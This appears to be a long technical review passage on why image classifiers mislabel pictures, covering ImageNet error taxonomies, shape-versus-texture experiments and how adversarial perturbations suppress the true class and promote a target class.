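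The program can't recognise non-prototypical examples by itself, so it uses the panel's list of them. It counts a mistake as a spurious correlation if the network's answer and a correct label appear together in at least two other photographs, which is true of 1,019 pairs of labels. In a typical case, the network labels a photograph of a skier in a ski mask, with mountains behind, as "ski" although no skis are visible. The program classifies any remaining mistakes as unexplained failures.

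For ViT-3B, the program's results can be compared with the panel's:

| Panel's category | Lookalike classes | Outside the list | Non-prototypical | Spurious | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike classes (242) | 192 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Outside the list (54) | 9 | 20 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Non-prototypical (30) | 13 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Spurious (52) | 10 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 23 |

The program found an explanation for 316 of the 378 mistakes, and its explanation matched the panel's for 73.1% of those. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 that didn't match and thought the panel's category was clearly better in 32.

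However, most of the agreement comes from lookalike classes. The panel attributed 52 mistakes to spurious correlations and the program attributed 31, but only 7 mistakes are on both lists. If the program had picked its 31 at random from the 378, about 4 would have matched. The totals are roughly similar, but the lists are almost completely different, so I wouldn't put much weight on either total.

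Across the 962 networks, the share of unexplained failures falls as accuracy rises. For manufactured objects, it falls about three times as fast once accuracy passes roughly 93%, where a prediction is counted as accurate if it matches any correct label for the image. As accuracy rises, spurious correlations cause a growing share of mistakes on manufactured objects, reaching 15% in the best networks, but a roughly constant share on living things. Lookalike classes account for up to 88% of mistakes on living things and up to 50% on manufactured objects.

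These shares don't show that shared features become a more important cause of mistakes as networks improve. They are shares of a shrinking total, so when unexplained failures become rarer, the other shares have to rise. The program also classifies a mistake by its label, without checking what in the picture produced it. A better network may still miss the evidence for the true class but choose a more plausible wrong label. The program would then classify the mistake as "lookalike" instead of "unexplained", even though the cause was the same.

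Non-prototypical examples showed no clear trend with accuracy. This may be partly because the list included only images that ViT-3B or Greedy Soups had mislabelled. An odd-looking whistle that hundreds of weaker networks mislabelled would be left out if both of those models labelled it correctly.

### What the categories leave open

None of the four categories matches the missing-features account. The non-prototypical category comes closest, but the panel's definition requires the object to be an unusual example of its class and to somewhat resemble the wrong label. An unusual stove that looks like a hamper lacks features of an ordinary stove, but it also has features of a hamper. A stove that looked like nothing in particular would not meet the definition.

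Confusions between lookalike classes, the largest category, could have either cause. For example, the hammerhead shark with its head out of view was labelled as another shark because a distinguishing feature was missing. A terrier whose coat happens to have another breed's colouring can be mislabelled because the picture has a feature that favours the wrong breed. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer would have to note whether the features that distinguish the true class were visible, and neither study recorded this.

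The remaining two categories fit the shared-features account better. The chinchilla in the photo with the syringe plausibly provided evidence for "hamster", and piles of dishes plausibly provided evidence for "dishwasher". These categories contain 106 of the 378 mistakes, or 28%. But the true object may still have scored poorly from the start in these cases, as with the bee on the feeder. The other 72% of mistakes are compatible with both accounts.

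Studies also draw the boundary between the categories differently. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) examined several hundred ImageNet pictures and listed similarity between classes as one of the causes of spurious correlations. Its example was "typewriter keyboard" and "computer keyboard", which the 2022 panel would presumably have put under lookalike classes.

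Judging mistakes by eye probably also favours the shared-features account. A reviewer who knows that the network labelled a photo "hamper" can look for anything resembling a hamper, and will often find it. Missing features are much harder to notice, especially when the network relies on one that people don't think of as part of the object. For example, few people would guess that a network mislabelled a monastery because the photo lacked greenery.

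Peychev and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes caused by missing context from their spurious category, which covers only cases where a cue is present and the network names the class that usually accompanies it. If a network fails to recognise a monastery because there are no trees around it, their program counts the mistake as a lookalike or as unexplained, depending on the label the network chose. They therefore have no separate count of these mistakes.

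Volkov and colleagues provide some evidence that missing context could be common. They cropped photographs to the largest marked object, which removed most of the surroundings. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6% for EVA-02 and from 75.4% to 69.8% for Gemma 4, an openly available multimodal model. If backgrounds hurt accuracy more than they helped, cropping should have raised it.

Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, since a network can get credit on the whole photograph for naming any of several objects. The crops can also be small and blurry. The results still show that many correct labels depend on something outside the object, or at least on seeing it at its usual size, so a photograph that lacks these cues may be mislabeled. They don't measure how many ordinary mistakes happen because the usual background is missing.

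The annotators who made the new labels also marked toys, drawings and other renditions of an object, which often lack the texture or material of the real thing. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, mislabels 21% of the photographs that show only a rendition, compared with 11% of all photographs with a single correct label. But only 410 of the 31,448 photographs are of this kind, so they account for about 2% of its mistakes. ImageNet-X showed the same pattern.

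All of these figures come from pictures that the reviewers did not alter. Nobody restored the stove's usual features or erased whatever looked like a hamper, so we can't tell from the reviews which change would have corrected the label. Vasudevan and colleagues have published the panel's assessment of each mistake, so another team could try both changes on the same 378 photographs.

### Frogs, ships and galaxies

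Two student researchers, Bennett and Min (2020), tried a repair on a very small scale in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*. They trained six networks of different designs on CIFAR-10 and compared their mistakes. All six confused cats with dogs and cars with trucks, in both directions. The networks mistook frogs for cats more often than cats for frogs, and three of them also mistook ships for planes more often than planes for ships.

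Bennett and Min proposed that two-way confusions come from real similarity in shape and one-way confusions from background interference. For example, a ship surrounded by blue might resemble a plane in the sky. Both explanations involve shared features, so the study did not compare the shared-features account with the missing-features account. Missing features could also produce a one-way confusion if the classifier tends to choose one particular class whenever the evidence is weak.

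Some of the asymmetry may come from how they counted. They drew a link from frog to cat if at least 30% of the mislabelled frogs were called cats. One of the networks, VGG16, mislabelled 36 of the 1,000 frogs in the test set and 152 of the 1,000 cats. If it had called 12 frogs cats and 12 cats frogs, that would be a third of the frog mistakes but only 8% of the cat mistakes. There would be a link from frog to cat but none from cat to frog, even though the two mistakes were equally common.

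They then checked whether the networks' scores could separate the two causes. For each mistake, they divided the score of the correct class by the score of the class the network chose. The ratios had similar distributions for two-way and one-way confusions, with no significant difference. This is not surprising, since a score ratio, like the margin, only measures how close the two scores were.

To correct the error, Bennett and Min took images of ships that VGG16 had labelled "plane" and computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the network's output. Many of these pixels were in the background. They drew boxes around the top 5% and set everything inside the boxes to zero except pixels that belonged to the ship. When they ran the network again, the label changed to "ship".

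This is the erasing half of the repair test, and the result favours the shared-features account for those pictures. But the paper shows it for only two ships, and it has no control in which boxes of the same size cover other parts of the background. That control matters because Jain and colleagues found that blanked-out squares can change a label by themselves. No one tried the other half of the test, which is to strengthen the ship's own features. If that had also corrected the label, the mistake would have needed both causes.

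Astronomers reviewing one classifier's mistakes found both causes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific Preparation for CSST*, trained a network to tell galaxies from nebulae and star clusters in Hubble Space Telescope images, as preparation for a Chinese space telescope. The network labelled 89% of 1,595 test images correctly. The researchers attributed its mistakes to similarity between classes, insufficient features and image noise.

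The researchers' examples of similarity include part of a galaxy with dense points of light like those in a star cluster, and part of the Eagle Nebula shaped like a galaxy's spiral arms. Their examples of insufficient features are images that show only the edge of a galaxy or cluster. Noise, such as a bright streak probably left by a satellite or comet, rarely caused a mistake. These descriptions are close to the shared-features and missing-features accounts, but the paper doesn't report how many mistakes fell under each, and the researchers judged the causes by eye.

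The two causes can also overlap. Zhang and colleagues point out that partial views of different objects, such as elliptical galaxies and globular clusters, can look alike. Cropping an image of a galaxy removes the features that identify it, and what remains may look just as much like a cluster.

In a separate test on 116 blurry images, the network mislabelled 17 of the 43 nebulae and clusters as galaxies, but only 1 of the 73 galaxies as a nebula or cluster. Two of the three other networks tested also mostly mistook nebulae and clusters for galaxies, while the third, a ResNet, more often made the opposite mistake. Networks may fall back on a default class when blur removes evidence, and different networks may have different defaults. But the mistakes could also come from resemblance, because a blurred star cluster looks like a smooth glow, as many galaxies do. With only two classes, we can't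 tell these explanations apart using the labels alone.

### Mistakes by newer models

No one seems to have reviewed the ImageNet mistakes of models from 2025 or 2026 the way the 2022 panel reviewed those of earlier models. Recent reviews mostly cover multimodal models that answer questions about pictures, where a wrong answer can come from poor reasoning as well as from misidentifying an object.

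In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) went further than most by testing their explanations. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possible spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one kind of case, a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day might lead a model to answer that it is raining.

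For each of the 194 explanations, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspicious feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept an explanation if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points better without the feature, or three pictures out of ten. Only 124 passed, so more than a third of the explanations that people had accepted by eye failed a fairly lenient test. Generated pictures are simpler than photographs, which may have hidden some real effects, but the result is still a reason to doubt any count based on inspection alone.

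The 124 confirmed cases also show that a feature can mislead a large multimodal model when the evidence for the right answer is still in the picture. They make up about 1% of the original errors, but that figure can't serve as an estimate of how common such mistakes are, because GPT-4o did the first round of selection. The researchers also searched only for spurious features, not for errors caused by missing features.

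The largest recent count, in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers 8,573 wrong answers by current models. The questions require viewers to infer something from a scene, such as whether a car would fit between two others. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. The two most common causes of failure were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%).

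The first of these sounds like the missing-features account, but the cue was in the picture and the model overlooked it or gave it too little weight. Something else in the scene may have outweighed it, which would fit the shared-features account. "Misidentifying an object" describes the mistake without giving a cause. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) divides errors into failures to detect an object, to recognise it and to understand its role in the scene, and a recognition error could also fit either account.

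*HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a clearer example, a question about where a person is looking. The person's head faces the viewer, but the eyes are turned to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered "toward the observer" all three times. The direction of the eyes is visible, but the position of the head seems to have outweighed it. The paper describes this as an illustration, though, and says that it does not establish the mechanism or how often such errors happen.

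Controlled questions could make such reviews more informative. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested four openly available models on pictures of celebrities, landmarks, plants, animals and other subjects. They asked each model whether the picture showed the subject, giving its correct name, then repeated the question with the names of three other subjects of the same kind. A model counted as recognising the subject only if it answered yes to the first question and no to the other three.

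A model can fail this test by rejecting the right name, perhaps because the evidence for it is too weak, or by accepting a wrong name, perhaps because the picture has features of something else. Vo and colleagues count both failures as "unknown entity". Reporting them separately would be an easy first step, especially if the wrong names were ones the model had actually given instead of random ones. This would still be weaker evidence than a repair test, since a model may accept a wrong name simply because it tends to answer yes. The researchers also caution that their categories are not causal ground truth and that an error may have no single source.

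## Removing a cue compared with adding a conflicting one

Unlike most reviewers of real mistakes, researchers who study shape and texture have altered thousands of images, but they still disagree about what the results mean. Some give an object the texture of another class and find that networks label the object by that texture. Others weaken the texture without replacing it and find that networks often still label the object correctly.

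The disagreement matters here because the two designs can produce different kinds of mistake. Adding elephant skin to a cat can give a network evidence of an elephant, while smoothing the cat's fur mostly removes evidence of a cat. The choice of experiment therefore partly determines which account of mislabelling the results appear to support.

### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known experiment is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs (convolutional neural networks), such as ResNet-50, build up their features from small neighbouring areas of a picture.

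The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur, and a bottle's texture was many bottles crowded together. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly.

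They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while keeping the first picture's main contours. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose among their usual thousand classes, and the researchers translated the results into the 16 categories. The measure they reported is called shape bias:

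shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

| Viewer | Followed shape | Followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In the paper's main example, ResNet-50 assigned 71.1% probability to "tabby cat" for an ordinary photo of a cat. When the same cat was shown with elephant skin, the model assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving about 0.1% for all other labels, including cats. The same three labels ranked highest, in the same order, for a picture of elephant skin alone.

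The preference for texture comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 62% without paintings, by training for longer on photographs with distorted colours, blur, noise and less severe cropping.

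### Two changes in one picture

Repainting a cat with elephant skin adds a cue for "elephant" but also removes the cat's fur. A network that then calls the cat an elephant therefore supports the shared-features account less clearly than it seems to. Suppose the cat's shape adds 4 points to the "cat" score and its fur adds 1.5, elephant skin adds 5 points to the "elephant" score, and the best of the other classes always scores 2.

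| Picture | Cat | Elephant | Best other class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5.5 | 0 | 2 | cat |
| Fur removed | 4 | 0 | 2 | cat |
| Fur kept, elephant skin added | 5.5 | 5 | 2 | cat |
| Fur replaced with elephant skin | 4 | 5 | 2 | elephant |
| Shape removed, fur kept | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | another class |

Only the fourth row is a cue-conflict image. In this example, removing the fur or adding the skin alone leaves the label as "cat", so the mistake requires both changes. With slightly different numbers, either change alone could be enough. Someone who has only the first and fourth images can't tell these cases apart, so a label that follows the texture is consistent with either account.

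One result from Geirhos and colleagues comes closer to the second row. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The right class was among its five highest-scoring labels for only 16.4% of them, compared with 92.9% for the original photographs. A painting's style doesn't belong to any ImageNet class, so losing the normal texture may be enough to cause this drop. However, the repainted pictures were also unlike anything the network had trained on, and brush strokes may resemble features of one of the thousand classes.

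Shape bias also excludes images whose label matches neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann and colleagues reported shape and texture matches separately, and their standard ResNet-50 chose the shape's category for 11.7% of cue-conflict images and the texture's for 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but about 40% of the images received some other label. Weak evidence for every class would explain those labels better than a strong resemblance to the texture's class, although the repainting may also have created features of a third class.

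Other evidence from the same paper points towards the shared-features account. Hermann and colleagues could extract more shape information from a network's later layers than its labels reflected. At least some of the evidence for the cat was therefore still in the network when it output "elephant", much as Zhou's two models still had information about the worker's distance when they output "hazard".

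### Weakening one cue at a time

In September 2025, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that cue conflict had given the wrong impression of these networks. They had three objections to the images and the procedure:

- The textures contain more than texture. They carry colour and pieces of shape, as when an aeroplane repainted with a clock texture has parts of clocks all over it.
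- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills much more of the picture than the shape does.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also objected to making a network choose between conflicting cues. The network may follow a cue because it is conspicuous, even if it hardly needs that cue to recognise ordinary photographs.

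They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with high confidence. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, meaning the parts of an object. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

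Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture. They chose from written names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category more than half of the probability. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| Viewer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
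|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 coped badly with shuffled pieces, which keep their texture, and well with smoothed pictures, the opposite of what would be expected if it worked mainly from texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mostly on local shape, and that cue conflict may have picked up this reliance because its textures contain local shapes. When they tested all thousand ImageNet classes, the 6-by-6 shuffle hurt recognition more than smoothing did for 88% of them. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebra,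 spider's web and guacamole.

They had two further reasons to reject a general texture bias. First, modern training more than doubled the performance a ResNet-50 retained under the 6-by-6 shuffle, with no change to the network's design. Second, networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and many of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

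The case depends heavily on the 6-by-6 shuffle, though. For 11 of the 12 networks in the study, smoothing the texture did more harm than the 3-by-3 shuffle. Networks that need an object's small-scale detail but not its overall layout are close to what Geirhos and colleagues originally described. They contrasted local textures with global shape, and their definition allowed a texture to contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a bottle texture. Part of the dispute is whether to call this small-scale detail "texture" or "local shape".

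An older experiment shows how much the result depends on how the cue is removed. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, scrambled photographs with a texture-generating program that keeps small features but not their arrangement. VGG-16 scored 79.4% on the scrambled pictures and 90.1% on the originals, so it kept about 88% of its accuracy. The network and task were different, but the program also avoids the hard edges that shuffling squares creates where they meet.

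Those edges lower accuracy on their own. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto the intact photographs. The basic ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 54% with the seams alone and to 7% with the full shuffle. The seams also interrupt some of the object's contours, so the drop to 54% isn't purely an artefact of the added edges, but the shuffle clearly adds something to the picture as well as removing something. The seams barely affected ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91% with the seams alone but 35% with the full shuffle.

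The rule that the right category needs more than half of the probability also makes the losses look larger. When the researchers instead took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer, the basic ResNet-50's figure for the 6-by-6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%. In some of the supposed failures, the network still ranked the right category first, only with a lower probability.

### Unclear images and a misleading ratio

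In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues examined whether the original images contain recognisable cues. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also agreed much less about texture, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.73 for shape (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So people in the original experiment who answered with the shape may often not have recognised the texture.

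The second problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. In Hermann and colleagues' figures, training a ResNet-50 partly on edge-filtered pictures raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 24.8%, mostly because the network became worse at recognising textures. Its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%, while its shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

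Restricting the list of possible answers distorts the results further. When all of ImageNet's classes were available, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from those averages, shape bias is 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one, for the same networks and images. With the full list, an average of three quarters of the labels matched neither cue, so most of the mistakes weren't the texture errors that made the experiment famous.

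Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. Ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, appear as white contours on black. Ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry and cheetah, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. There are 6,000 source photographs, 300 per category. The score for each cue, called its sensitivity, uses the position of the right class in the network's full ranking:

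sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

where r is the rank of the right class for each of the N pictures. First place earns 1, second place ½ and hundredth place 0.01, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images. The newer OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, trained on very large image collections, consistently preferred shape on the new test, whereas most OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference on the cue-conflict images.

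However, the figure of 0.49 is hard to apply to a cat. It compares a network's success on hourglass outlines with its success on strawberry skin, different objects each chosen because one cue identifies it well. When the researchers tried less distinctive categories, the test no longer detected most of the effects they expected from different kinds of training.

They also judged the rival tests by those expected effects. They compared ResNet-50s trained in four ways that ought to encourage the use of shape, and REFINED-BIAS showed an increase in shape preference for all four. Cue conflict did so less consistently, and the suppression test from Burgert and colleagues did not show the expected shift. But the expectation may be wrong for some of these networks. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures made from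 the same pieces, arranged to form two different objects. Training on repainted pictures raised shape bias but had little or no effect on how well networks distinguished the objects in these pairs, so a network can apparently learn to ignore texture without learning much about overall shape.

### Matching the damage

In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues criticized suppression on different grounds in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They pointed out that the loss of accuracy depends on both how much the network needs a cue and how much useful information the edit destroys. If shuffling destroys most of the useful information in a picture and smoothing destroys very little, shuffling will lower accuracy more for any network.

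Burgert and colleagues' checks on their own edits suggest that this could be a problem. They measured how much of each cue survived, with the original picture scoring 1. A 6-by-6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape, while a filter almost identical to the one in the main experiment left 0.52 of the texture. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because they measure different properties of the image. Jiang and colleagues also showed that sliding a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measure, though the object is as recognisable as before.

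They therefore put both kinds of edit on one scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). A fixed program, separate from the networks under test, measures the strength of coarse and fine patterns in different regions of each picture. From the unedited pictures, the researchers find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. They then compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, before and after an edit:

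SDI = 1 − J(edited) / J(original)

If an edit lowers J from 2 to 1.5, its SDI is 0.25. Two edits with the same SDI reduce the separation between the categories to the same degree, at least by these measurements.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly. They tried many strengths of each on 800 ImageNet photographs selected as in the earlier study. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more of their accuracy under blur than under distortion. This result reverses the 2025 conclusion and suggests that these networks depend more on texture than on shape.

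Matching seems to have mattered, because the results were less uniform without it. At one representative setting of each edit, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, but EfficientNet kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. The five vision transformers in the study averaged about 84% for both.

The reversal has more than one possible cause, however, because Jiang and colleagues changed the edits as well as the scale. Distortion may disrupt shape more gently than shuffling because it leaves no seams. Blur weakens texture less selectively than the bilateral filter because it also softens the object's contours. In their measurements, blur reduced one of the two shape scores to 0.57, so some of the accuracy networks lost under blur may have been due to lost shape. Running the original shuffle and filter at matched SDI values would show how much of the reversal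 comes from the calibration.

The SDI also depends on its measurements. If these are less sensitive to blur than the networks are, a blurred picture will get too low an SDI, and the networks will look more dependent on texture than they are. Other ways of measuring the separation between categories gave broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues still limit their conclusion to the edits, networks, photographs and measurements they used.

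### Which cue wins and which cue the network needs

Jiang and colleagues also argue that the 2018 and 2025 results needn't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Cue conflict measures cue preference, or which cue decides the label when two cues disagree, while suppression measures feature reliance, or how much recognition of ordinary pictures depends on a cue.

The imaginary cat classifier can recognize a cat without its fur but not without its shape. Yet when elephant skin replaces the fur, it labels the image "elephant". A suppression experiment would correctly show that the classifier relies on shape, and a cue-conflict experiment would correctly show that texture outweighs shape when the two conflict.

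Measuring reliance shows which missing features are likely to cause a mislabel, and measuring preference shows which features from another class can override the right ones. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) measured preference with cue-conflict images and found that standard networks mostly follow texture, while language-guided training shifts them towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested its networks with both cue conflict and patch shuffling, which seems the better practice.

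There is a good reply to critics of cue conflict. Geirhos and colleagues had already tried removing texture, by turning photographs into silhouettes and edge drawings, and their networks did much worse on these than people did. They didn't rely on that result because networks tend to fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture, so the drop in accuracy could mean that the networks needed texture, or only that they hadn't been trained on such pictures.

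A cue-conflict image is unfamiliar too, but if the added texture misleads the network, the wrong label should be the texture's category. With 16 categories, a network answering at random would choose that category about 6% of the time. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues tested chose it 48% of the time. General confusion can't easily explain a rate that high, so the added texture must have supplied evidence for its own class, even if some of that evidence was colour or local shape.

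Geirhos and colleagues had also anticipated some of the later objections. In one control, they filled an object's silhouette with another category's texture and left the background white, so the texture no longer covered the whole picture. The networks' texture bias was weaker, which gives some support to the objection about backgrounds, but the results were harder to interpret. In another, they told people to ignore shape and name the texture, and people still showed a substantial shape bias. How people understood the task therefore can't fully explain the original result for people. Another possible explanation is that people often can't recognise the textures, as Kim and colleagues found.

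### What suppression leaves out

Suppression studies provide much less evidence about wrong labels, because Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both reported how much accuracy the networks kept, not which labels replaced the right ones. When the basic ResNet-50 fails on pictures cut into 36 shuffled squares, the same drop in accuracy could reflect two different patterns of errors. The network's answers might scatter over many classes, as the missing-features account predicts. Or something the edit added might make them concentrate on a few classes such as "crossword puzzle", as happened when Jain and colleagues blacked out squares.

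Suppressing a cue also can't show how often another class's features cause mistakes, because it isn't designed to add any. A network could keep all its accuracy on smoothed images and still label every cat with elephant-skin texture an elephant.

The choice of photographs also limits the conclusions. Most of the 800 pictures in the 2025 study were ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with high confidence, so they probably started with large margins. The imaginary cat leads by 3.5 points, so it would still be labelled correctly after losing the 1.5 that come from its fur. The same loss would cause an error for a cat in an awkward pose that led by only 1 point. Texture may therefore matter more in the pictures that classifiers get wrong than in the ones researchers chose for these tests.

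The two pictures missing from the cat example would be fairly easy to make. One would show an intact cat in front of a wall of elephant skin. If a network labelled the cat an elephant, the added skin would be enough to cause the mistake without any loss of fur. The other would show a cat repainted with a pattern that belongs to no class. If the network mislabelled this cat, and the wrong labels varied from one such pattern to another, the missing fur would be the more likely cause.

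## What adversarial changes take away and what they add

An adversarial perturbation can change a classifier's label without changing the image in a way a person would notice, unlike repainting a cat with elephant skin. A computer finds the perturbation by searching for tiny changes that have a large effect on the classifier's scores. These perturbations are useful test cases because researchers have the original image and can compare every score and feature in the two versions.

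The search uses the network itself to calculate how much a slight increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the scores of interest. It then shifts every value a little in the direction that helps, recalculates, and repeats, keeping the accumulated change within a fixed limit. The most common version is projected gradient descent (PGD). Some researchers limit how far any single value can move, for example to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, while others limit the combined size of all the changes.

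These changes matter because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. Suppose moving any one of them across its full range would change the vase score by only 0.05 points, up for some and down for others. If the computer moves every number by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the vase score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8 points, which is more than the clear teapot's lead of 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.1.

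An untargeted attack tries to lower the true class's probability, and any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack tries to raise the probability of one chosen class. Removing features of the true class and adding features of a wrong one can both help either attack, because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all classes.

In the textbook example, a classifier gives a picture of a chicken probabilities of 21% for cat, 69% for chicken and 10% for dog. An untargeted attack reverses the training adjustment, so it pushes the chicken logit down and the cat and dog logits up. An attack that targets "dog" pushes the dog logit up in proportion to 0.90, and the chicken and cat logits down in proportion to 0.69 and 0.21. In both attacks, the total upward push equals the total downward push. We therefore can't tell from the attacker's goal what the attack did to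 the picture, but Kang and colleagues found that adversarial digits produce unusually large features, which suggests that the attack adds something.

### Suppression and promotion, square by square

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured both effects in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*. They computed targeted perturbations for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using four kinds of attack on two networks, and divided each photograph into squares of 13 by 13 pixels. They undid the perturbation in one square at a time and recorded how much the true class's logit rose and how much the target class's logit fell.

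The measure they reported is the promotion-suppression ratio:

r = log₂(fall in target logit / rise in true logit)

If r is above 1, the perturbation in that square raises the target's score more than twice as much as it lowers the true class's score, and Xu and colleagues call it promotion-dominated. If r is below −1, it is suppression-dominated, and between −1 and 1 it is balanced. Suppose the true class is teapot and the target is vase, and undoing one square's perturbation raises the teapot score by 0.2 and lowers the vase score by 0.8. The vase change is 4 times the teapot change, so r is 2, and the perturbation in that square mainly promotes vase.

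In the researchers' examples, an attack suppresses the true class and promotes the target class in the same picture, but often in different places. One attack made a network label a Japanese spaniel "bullfrog". The changes on the dog's face mainly suppressed "spaniel", while changes in the area the network used as evidence for a bullfrog mainly promoted "bullfrog". When the researchers changed the target to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer", the squares where changes promoted the target moved. Where the same area mattered to both classes, as when a bald eagle was labelled a hen, the changes tended to suppress one class and promote the other about equally. For a badger labelled a computer, changes in most squares promoted the target.

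They also looked at units inside a third network that respond to recognisable things. When an attack changed an image's label from airliner to seashore, late-layer units for aeroplanes responded less and those for beaches responded more. The response of an early-layer unit for blue hardly changed, presumably because blue already suited both sky and sea.

Another experiment tested whether suppression alone could produce a wrong label. The attack could alter only the region that identified a flatworm as a flatworm, but it still had to reach the label "knot". It succeeded, but the largest change in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. The experiment used only one picture, and requiring the label "knot" makes promotion necessary almost by definition. An untargeted attack confined to the same region might have needed a much smaller change.

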